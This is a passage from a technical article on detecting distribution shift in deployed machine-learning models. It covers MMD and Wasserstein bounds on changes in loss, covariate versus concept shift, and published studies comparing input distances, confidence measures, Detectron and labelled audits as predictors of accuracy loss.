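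If collecting n cases takes too long, the operator can accept a larger minimum detectable shift, store more reference cases, or choose a representation with fewer irrelevant dimensions. A longer window can add little delay, because a large shift sets off the alarm before new cases fill the window. In Leong's study, doubling the window from 100 to 200 prompts raised the average delay only from 40 to 46 steps.

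The reference sample should stay fixed as the windows move forward. Microsoft's default setup compares new data with recent production data, which can hide slow drift. If brightness rises by 0.01 standard deviations a week, a comparison with inputs from four weeks earlier always shows a shift of 0.04, while a comparison with a fixed reference sample shows 0.52 after a year.

An operator can also use two windows of different lengths and divide the permitted false alarms between them. If the clinic tests both a one-week and a three-week window every week, the significance level for each test is 0.05/104. At 80% power, the one-week window then detects a change of 0.30 standard deviations, and the three-week window detects a change of 0.20.

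## Whether a larger distance means a worse model

With a properly set threshold, an alarm is good evidence that the inputs have changed. Most operators care more about whether the model now makes more mistakes. Under covariate shift, a short argument connects a change in the inputs to the model's error.

### Bounds on the change in loss

Let r(x) be the model's expected loss on an input x, averaged over the labels that such an input can have. If the loss is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, r(x) is the error rate at x. Covariate shift leaves P(Y|X) alone, so r stays the same and only the frequency of each x changes. Writing E_P and E_Q for averages over P and Q, and p and q for their densities, the average loss changes by

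E_Q r(X) − E_P r(X) = ∫ r(x)(q(x) − p(x)) dx

If r is L-Lipschitz, then r/L is one of the functions in the dual form of W1, so the loss rises by at most L · W1(P,Q). If r lies in the kernel's reproducing kernel Hilbert space and has norm B there, then r/B is one of the functions over which the MMD takes its maximum, so the loss rises by at most B · MMD(P,Q). Adding a constant to r does not change the integral, so the MMD bound only requires that r minus some constant lie in the space.

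The actual change can be anywhere below these upper limits. In the six-point example, with {0, 1, 2} as the reference sample and {1, 2, 6} as the window, W1 is 2. The table shows three models whose error rates all have L = 0.05, so the limit for each is a rise of 10 percentage points.

| Error rate at x | Average on the reference sample | Average on the window | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05x | 5% | 15% | +10 points |
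| 0.40 − 0.05x | 35% | 25% | −10 points |
| 0.05 × the distance from x to 3 | 10% | 10% | none |

W1 and MMD have no sign, so the same values can occur whether the model got worse, got better or did not change.

### What the bounds assume

The bounds require P(Y|X) to stay the same. If it changes, r changes from r_P to r_Q, and the change in average loss has two parts:

(E_Q r_P(X) − E_P r_P(X)) + E_Q(r_Q(X) − r_P(X))

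W1 and the MMD bound only the first bracketed part. The rest comes from concept shift, which no distance between input distributions can bound.

The bounds also require r to be smooth, and error rates often are not. Suppose a screening network flags every image above some score, and women whose images score close to that threshold have a 2% chance of cancer. The network is wrong 2% of the time just below the threshold and 98% of the time just above it. Because the error rate jumps, L is infinite and the bound gives no limit. A loss that varies continuously with the network's score avoids this.

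The MMD bound is even more demanding. Suppose the error rate is 5% in most places but rises to 60% in a Gaussian-shaped bump. If the bump is as wide as the kernel's bandwidth, B is 0.55. If it is narrower than about 0.71 bandwidths, it lies outside the Gaussian kernel's space and B is infinite. A small enough bandwidth would make B finite, but small bandwidths reduce the test's power in high dimensions.

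Even when L and B are finite, the operator rarely knows them, because they depend on both the network and how the true probability of each label varies with the input. Labelled reference data can show how steeply the error rate varies where P has many inputs, but a shift may move inputs to places where P has few. L is a maximum, so the steepest place alone determines it. If the error rate rises by 50 points over a distance of 0.1 anywhere, L is at least 5, and any W1 above 0.2 gives a limit of more than 100 points.

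Finally, the operator has only an estimate of the distance. For uniform data in the 10-dimensional unit cube and a window of 500, the plug-in W1 averages at least 0.44 without any shift. With L = 0.5, the calculated limit on the rise would then average about 22 points or more. The MMD does better. For standard Gaussian data in 10 dimensions with 500 inputs per sample, an estimate of zero is compatible with an MMD of about 0.04, which allows a rise of about 2 points when B = 0.55.

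### A bound for prediction intervals

*Wasserstein-Regularized Conformal Prediction under General Distribution Shift* (Xu, Xie and colleagues, 2025) applies the same idea to conformal prediction, which turns a model's single prediction into an interval. Standard conformal prediction measures the model's absolute errors on labelled calibration data, takes a percentile of them, such as the 90th, and adds a margin of that size on either side of each new prediction. If new data resemble the calibration data, about 90% of the intervals contain the true value. This share is called the coverage, and a shift can reduce it.

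Their bound uses W, the W1 distance between the distribution of errors on the calibration data and the distribution of errors after the shift. If the density of the calibration errors never exceeds D, the coverage changes by at most √(2DW). They then split W into two parts. One is the W1 distance between the input distributions, multiplied by a Lipschitz constant. The other is a measure of how much the relation between inputs and outputs has changed, multiplied by a second constant. Older bounds used total variation, which does not depend on where the two distributions of errors differ.

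The square root makes the bound loose for small shifts. Suppose the calibration errors are uniform between 0 and 1, so D = 1, and every error grows by 0.025. Coverage falls from 90% to 87.5%, but the bound allows a fall of 22 points. The bound guarantees a change of at most 5 points only if W is below 0.00125. With 1,200 calibration errors and 500 new ones, the plug-in W1 averages about 0.017 even without a shift, so no operator could establish that W is that small from samples of that size.

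Another problem is that the constant in the concept-shift part is infinite if an input from before the shift and one from after it have the same correct output but the model's errors on them differ. This must be common in practice.

Xu and colleagues mainly use the bound to train models. They reweight the calibration data to correct for covariate shift and add a penalty during training to reduce the remaining distance. On six datasets, this reduced the coverage gap to 3.2%, with intervals 37% smaller on average than those of a method designed for the worst case. This is good evidence that reducing the distance helps, but it does not show that the distance accurately predicts how much coverage will be lost.

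### A harmless shift, a small group and a change of labels

Suppose each image file records the temperature of the scanner room, which is unrelated to cancer and which the model ignores. If every reading rises by 10 units, W1 is 10 and the error rate does not change. If the readings have a standard deviation of 1 and the bandwidth is also 1, the MMD is 1.07, compared with a maximum of 1.41. The operator could remove this feature from the comparison, but only after noticing that it is irrelevant.

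The distance can also be small when the model fails badly on a few inputs. Suppose 1% of a clinic's traffic moves into a group of patients for whom the model's error rate is 60% instead of 5%. The average error rate rises by 0.01 × (60 − 5), or 0.55 percentage points. W1 between the old and new traffic is only 1% of the distance between this group and the other patients. A window of 200 contains two such patients on average, but 13% of windows (0.99²⁰⁰) contain none, so no statistic computed from those windows can detect the group.

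An overall error count would not reveal it either, because detecting a rise from 5% to 5.55% with 80% power takes about 26,000 labelled cases in each sample. The harm to patients in the group is severe, but it looks small when averaged over all patients.

Pure concept shift is simpler. P and Q are equal, so both population distances are zero, whatever happens to the error rate.

Mixed cases are harder, because the same change in the inputs can come with different changes in accuracy. For example, an image pattern might appear in 98% of women with cancer and 2% of women without, and a model might flag every image with the pattern. At a prevalence of 2%, the pattern appears in 3.9% of images and the model is wrong 2% of the time. If the pattern's share rises to 6.8% through covariate shift, half of the women with the pattern still have cancer, and the error rate rises to 3.4%. If the share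 rises to 6.8% because prevalence has risen to 5%, the error rate stays at 2%. The inputs have the same distribution in both cases, so every distance between inputs is the same, and the cases can't be distinguished without labels.

*Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (2022) proves that no one can work out a model's accuracy on new data without an assumption about the kind of shift, even if they know the whole joint distribution of the old data and the exact distribution of the new inputs. No single method can therefore be right for both covariate shift and label shift.

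### Early attempts to predict accuracy from distance

These examples show what can happen but not how often it does. A distance could still be a useful guide if harmful shifts tended to be large and harmless ones small.

Deng and Zheng (2020), in *Are Labels Always Necessary for Classifier Accuracy Evaluation?*, found strong evidence that accuracy falls as distance grows. They made 1,600 altered versions of a set of labelled photographs by replacing the backgrounds and changing properties such as brightness, colour and rotation. For each version, they computed the Fréchet distance to the training data, using features from the classifier's last hidden layer. The rank correlation between distance and accuracy was about −0.91, where −1 would mean that accuracy fell with every increase in distance. They found about the same correlation for handwritten digits.

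They then fitted a straight line to these artificial sets and used it to predict accuracy on real ones. For photographs, the results were:

| Dataset | Accuracy predicted from distance | True accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Pascal | 83.9% | 86.1% |
| ImageNet | 83.2% | 88.8% |
| Caltech | 79.8% | 93.4% |

The line predicts lower accuracy for larger distances, so Caltech was the furthest from the training data and Pascal the nearest. Yet the model was most accurate on Caltech and least accurate on Pascal. Deng and Zheng explain that Caltech's photographs show prominent objects against simple backgrounds. They are easy to classify even though they look unlike the training photographs. Three datasets are too few to establish a positive correlation, but they are enough to show that the strong negative correlation in the artificial sets came partly from how the researchers made them, since each alteration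 made the images both less like the training data and harder to classify.

A neural network that also received the mean and spread of the features predicted 89.4% for Caltech. The direction in which the data had moved was more useful than the distance.

Guillory, Shankar and colleagues (2021), in *Predicting with Confidence on Unseen Distributions*, tested this transfer from artificial to natural shifts with 12 network designs trained on ImageNet. For each measure, they fitted a line relating it to the loss of accuracy on artificially corrupted images, then used that line to predict accuracy on other datasets. One measure was the difference of confidences, which is the fall in the average probability that the network assigns to its chosen class.

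On new kinds of artificial corruption, the Fréchet distance and the difference of confidences predicted accuracy equally well, each with an average error of 3.9 points. On natural shifts, such as sketches and video frames, the difference of confidences was off by 5.0 points and the MMD by 10. Using the network's average confidence as its predicted accuracy, which requires no fitting, was off by 9.2 points and beat most of the distances.

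Guillory and colleagues conclude that distances such as the Fréchet distance and the MMD fail to give reliable estimates of the change in accuracy. That is a little harsh on the MMD, whose predictions were wrong by 10 points on average, compared with 23 points for assuming no loss of accuracy. But an error of 10 points is still too large for an operator who needs to know whether accuracy has fallen by 5 points or 15.

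### Evidence from 2026

More recent studies mostly confirm that distance and harm come apart, and they do so with realistic changes of equipment and better controls.

Guan and Zhou (2026), in *Detecting Performance Degradation under Data Shift in Pathology Vision-Language Model*, compared tissue images from two hospitals with images from three reference hospitals. Each of the first two used a different make of scanner from the reference hospitals. They drew 20 batches of 5,000 images from each hospital, with tumours in half of the images. For batches from either of the first two hospitals, the MMD and the Wasserstein distance were about 25 times as large as for batches from the reference hospitals. The model's AUROC fell by about 0.25 at one of the two and rose by 0.03 to 0.05 at the other. The Mahalanobis distance was about twice as large at the hospital where the AUROC rose as at the one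 where it fell.

The factor of 25 is probably too high, because the researchers compared the reference batches with a dataset that contained the same images. This affects both hospitals equally, so the contrast between them still holds. However, each hospital's 20 batches share a scanner and staining, so the 40 batches provide only two independent cases.

In *Detectable, Task-Relevant, or Harmful?*, Badea, Rotaru and colleagues (2026) constructed changes that certainly do no harm. Their chest X-ray networks represent each image with 1,024 features and compute each of 18 outputs as a weighted sum of those features. Because there are far fewer outputs than features, many changes to the features cancel out in all 18 sums. The researchers added such changes to every image's features. The outputs stayed the same to 13 decimal places, but an MMD test on the features, reduced to 64 principal components,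 detected a shift all six times. An MMD test on five of the outputs never detected one.

A monitor of hidden layers can therefore react to changes that don't affect the model's outputs, just as a monitor of raw inputs can. Under 30 real alterations to the images, such as blur and noise, typically about 87% of the squared change in the features was in directions that had no effect on the five outputs the study examined.

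The researchers also tried to predict how much each alteration would raise the Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the label. They fitted a line on nine kinds of alteration in one network and tested it on the tenth kind in another. Using the average change in the predicted probabilities gave an error of 0.0068, compared with 0.0148 for always guessing the average increase. Using the MMD on the features did no better than always guessing the average.

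The order was reversed for the loss of AUROC. Predicting it from the feature MMD gave an error 57% as large as the guess's, while predicting it from the change in probabilities gave an error 163% as large. A signal that predicts one kind of harm can therefore be useless for another. This fits the mammography case, where AUROC held up on the scanner where the threshold had failed.

Both networks, with AUROCs of 0.733 and 0.714, had missed the study's own minimum of 0.75. The result with harmless changes also held in two other networks, which had AUROCs above 0.76 and passed a lower minimum of 0.70. In these networks, however, the feature MMD predicted the rise in the Brier score better than guessing. The evidence that an alarm can be harmless is therefore much stronger than the evidence that the MMD cannot predict the Brier score.

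In some applications, a monitor can estimate a model's error without labels. *Label-Free Performance Monitoring of Wireless Foundation Models* (Darabi, Jalali and colleagues, 2026) does this for models that estimate how a radio channel distorts a signal. Each transmission includes pilot symbols that the receiver knows, so a monitor can hide some of them from the model and check the model's estimates against them. The detector raises an alarm when this error grows, not when the inputs change. In simulations, it met its target for false alarms in 113 of 135 cases, and in 128 when the researchers adjusted the threshold to allow for unusually large errors.

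Even a direct measure of error can be a poor way to choose a model. In one simulation by Darabi and colleagues, a receiver that always used the channel estimator with the lowest squared error failed to decode 33% to 39% of data blocks. With a standard method that doesn't use a neural network, the receiver failed to decode only 16% to 17%.

In tabular data, too, a larger distance does not always mean a less accurate model. *When to Trust a PFN* reports harmless shifts in census and hospital readmission records, and therefore adds an estimate of accuracy loss to its shift detector. The June 2026 study of safety classifiers does not address this question, because it measured how quickly detectors reacted, not whether the classifiers lost accuracy.

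### How often P(Y|X) changes

The bounds cover only covariate shift, so their usefulness depends on how much of the accuracy lost in practice comes from it. Liu, Wang and colleagues examined this in *On the Need for a Language Describing Distribution Shifts* (2023), using census and traffic data. They trained models in one place or period, tested them in another, and divided the loss of accuracy between changes in P(X) and changes in P(Y|X). They separated the two by comparing P(Y|X) across the two settings on inputs that are common in both.

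| Trained on → used on | Loss of accuracy | Share due to P(Y\|X) |
|---|---|---|
| Taxi trips, New York → Bogotá | 16.1 points | 100% |
| Income, California → Puerto Rico | 10.3 points | 89% |
| Public health insurance, Nebraska → Louisiana | 16.5 points | 62% |
| Public health insurance, 2010 → 2017 | 6.4 points | 13% |

Changes in P(Y|X) caused most of the loss in 87% of the 169 pairs with a loss of more than 8 points, according to the main text, though the introduction gives 80%. An August 2025 revision, *Rethinking Distribution Shifts* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2023), extended the work to eight datasets and 172 pairs and again found that changes in P(Y|X) were the most common.

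The 169 pairs include only those where accuracy fell a lot, so these figures do not show that four in five of all shifts are concept shifts. Most of the pairs also compare different places, while a monitor usually follows one place over time, and in the table the change over time came mostly from P(X). Liu and colleagues attribute the changes in P(Y|X) to missing variables. For example, the same education and job bring a different income in Puerto Rico because the local economy differs, and the data do not describe the economy. They expect this to be rarer with images and text, where the input usually contains most of what determines the label. An operator therefore has more reason to distrust a small input distance for a table of a dozen columns than for a collection of photographs.

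### Alternatives and what they assume

A classifier-based test trains a new classifier to tell reference inputs from recent ones and raises an alarm if the classifier succeeds on held-out inputs. It adapts to the data and needs no kernel, but it still measures only how different the inputs are. With equal sample sizes, the best possible accuracy is (1 + total variation)/2. In the scanner-room temperature example, the classifier would almost always be right, although the shift is harmless. In Guillory and colleagues' study, using such classifiers to predict a model's accuracy under natural shifts was hardly better than assuming that accuracy would not drop.

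The same classifier can be more useful for weighting the reference data. Its output gives an estimate of q(x)/p(x), which is how much more common an input has become. Weighting the losses on labelled reference cases by this ratio gives an estimate of the new average loss, which, unlike a distance, can show whether the loss has risen or fallen. The estimate is correct only under covariate shift, and only if every kind of recent input also occurs in the reference data. In the cancer example, it would be 3.4% whether the cause was covariate shift or a higher prevalence. When the shift is large, few reference cases get much weight, so the estimate is also less precise. If the mean of a Gaussian moves by 2 standard deviations, 1,200 weighted reference cases give an average about as precise as 22 unweighted ones.

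*Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues, 2026) reproduces the observed shift on old labelled data and measures the model's performance there. This requires knowing what caused the shift. For example, more records may lack an income because the customers have changed or because a data pipeline has broken, and each cause needs a different simulation. In experiments with simulated faults, treating the two causes separately generally gave better estimates. It also showed how much performance a repair would recover.

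Estimating accuracy from a model's confidence requires no model of the shift, but it assumes that confidence and accuracy continue to fall together. They did in Guan and Zhou's study, where confidence fell at the hospital where the AUROC fell and rose at the other, though with two hospitals that could easily be chance. The assumption fails when a model is confidently wrong. Guillory and colleagues also tested photographs that other researchers had selected because they fool classifiers. On these, the estimate from the difference of confidences was off by 39 points, though it was still the best of the measures they tested.

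Disagreement tests ask how far the training data determine the answers on the new inputs. In Detectron, the test that Ginsberg, Liang and Krishnan, in *A Learning Based Hypothesis Test for Harmful Covariate Shift*, propose, the steps are as follows:

1. Train new classifiers that agree with the deployed model on the training data but disagree with it as often as possible on a set of unseen inputs from P.
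2. Record how much disagreement they achieve, which gives the level to expect without a shift.
3. Do the same with recent inputs in place of the unseen ones.
4. Raise an alarm if the disagreement is higher than expected.

If recent inputs resemble the training data, a new classifier cannot disagree with the original model on them without also disagreeing with it on the training data. Ginsberg and colleagues tested samples of 10, 20 and 50 unlabelled inputs, much smaller than those needed to estimate most distances, and reported higher power than other methods on photographs, tissue images and heart disease records.

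Detectron may also raise an alarm for a harmless shift, because a new classifier can disagree with the original model even where the original is correct. In the temperature example, a flexible new classifier could use the higher readings to recognise recent images and then disagree on all of them. Like every method without labels, Detectron cannot detect pure concept shift. It also has to train new classifiers for every test.

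A small labelled audit needs the fewest assumptions. If the operator correctly labels a random sample of recent inputs, the error rate in that sample estimates the model's current error rate under any kind of shift. If the old error rate is known precisely and the test has a 5% false alarm rate, detecting a rise from 5% to 10% with 80% power takes about 150 labels, while detecting a rise from 5% to 6% takes about 3,100.

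Prediction-powered methods use predicted losses to reduce the number of labels an audit needs. They average the predicted losses over all recent inputs, then add the average difference between true and predicted losses on the labelled inputs. The resulting estimate is correct on average, however bad the predictions are. If the differences have half the variance of the losses, the audit needs about half as many labels. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* builds a sequential test on this principle to detect a rise in expected loss rather than a change in the inputs.

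### Input distances as early warnings

Researchers who defend input monitoring mostly accept that a distance does not measure harm to a model's performance. Kore and colleagues argue that hospitals should use it to decide when to label data. If labels are slow or expensive to get, a hospital can wait for an alarm before running a full evaluation. Guan and Zhou likewise recommend using the distance as an early signal of change, followed by a check of the model's confidence.

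Kore and colleagues add that drift can make an audit misleading. Suppose a hospital checks 90 alerts for men and 10 for women each month because 90% of its patients are men. It finds 7 false alerts among the men's and 2 among the women's, so the overall false-alert rate is 9%. If 90% of the patients are later women and the rate for each sex stays the same, the true overall rate is about 19%, but an audit with the old quotas still gives 9%. Measuring the distance between the old and new patient populations would reveal the problem.

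Their figures also suggest that average performance can stay stable while the model gets worse on a particular disease. When they changed the mix of patients from two hospital sites, the aggregate scores changed by less than 3%, while the scores for individual diseases changed more.

An early warning is most worthwhile when large changes are rare. A clinic that replaces a scanner every few years loses little by labelling 150 cases after each alarm, even if most alarms follow harmless changes. An early warning is less worthwhile when inputs change all the time. If harmless changes set off alarms nearly as often as harmful ones, labelling after alarms finds harm hardly more often than labelling windows at random. If the clinic labelled cases only after alarms, it could miss a concept shift indefinitely, so it would still need some audits on a fixed schedule.

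An input comparison can also show the operator which cases to label. In the example with the 1% group, a window of 2,000 contains about 20 patients from that group. If their images are distinctive enough, the operator can use the MMD's witness function to find them among the inputs that have become more common. Labeling ten of them is then enough to distinguish an error rate of 60% from one of 5%. At least three of the ten answers will be wrong 99% of the time if the error rate is 60%, but only 1% of the time if it is 5%.
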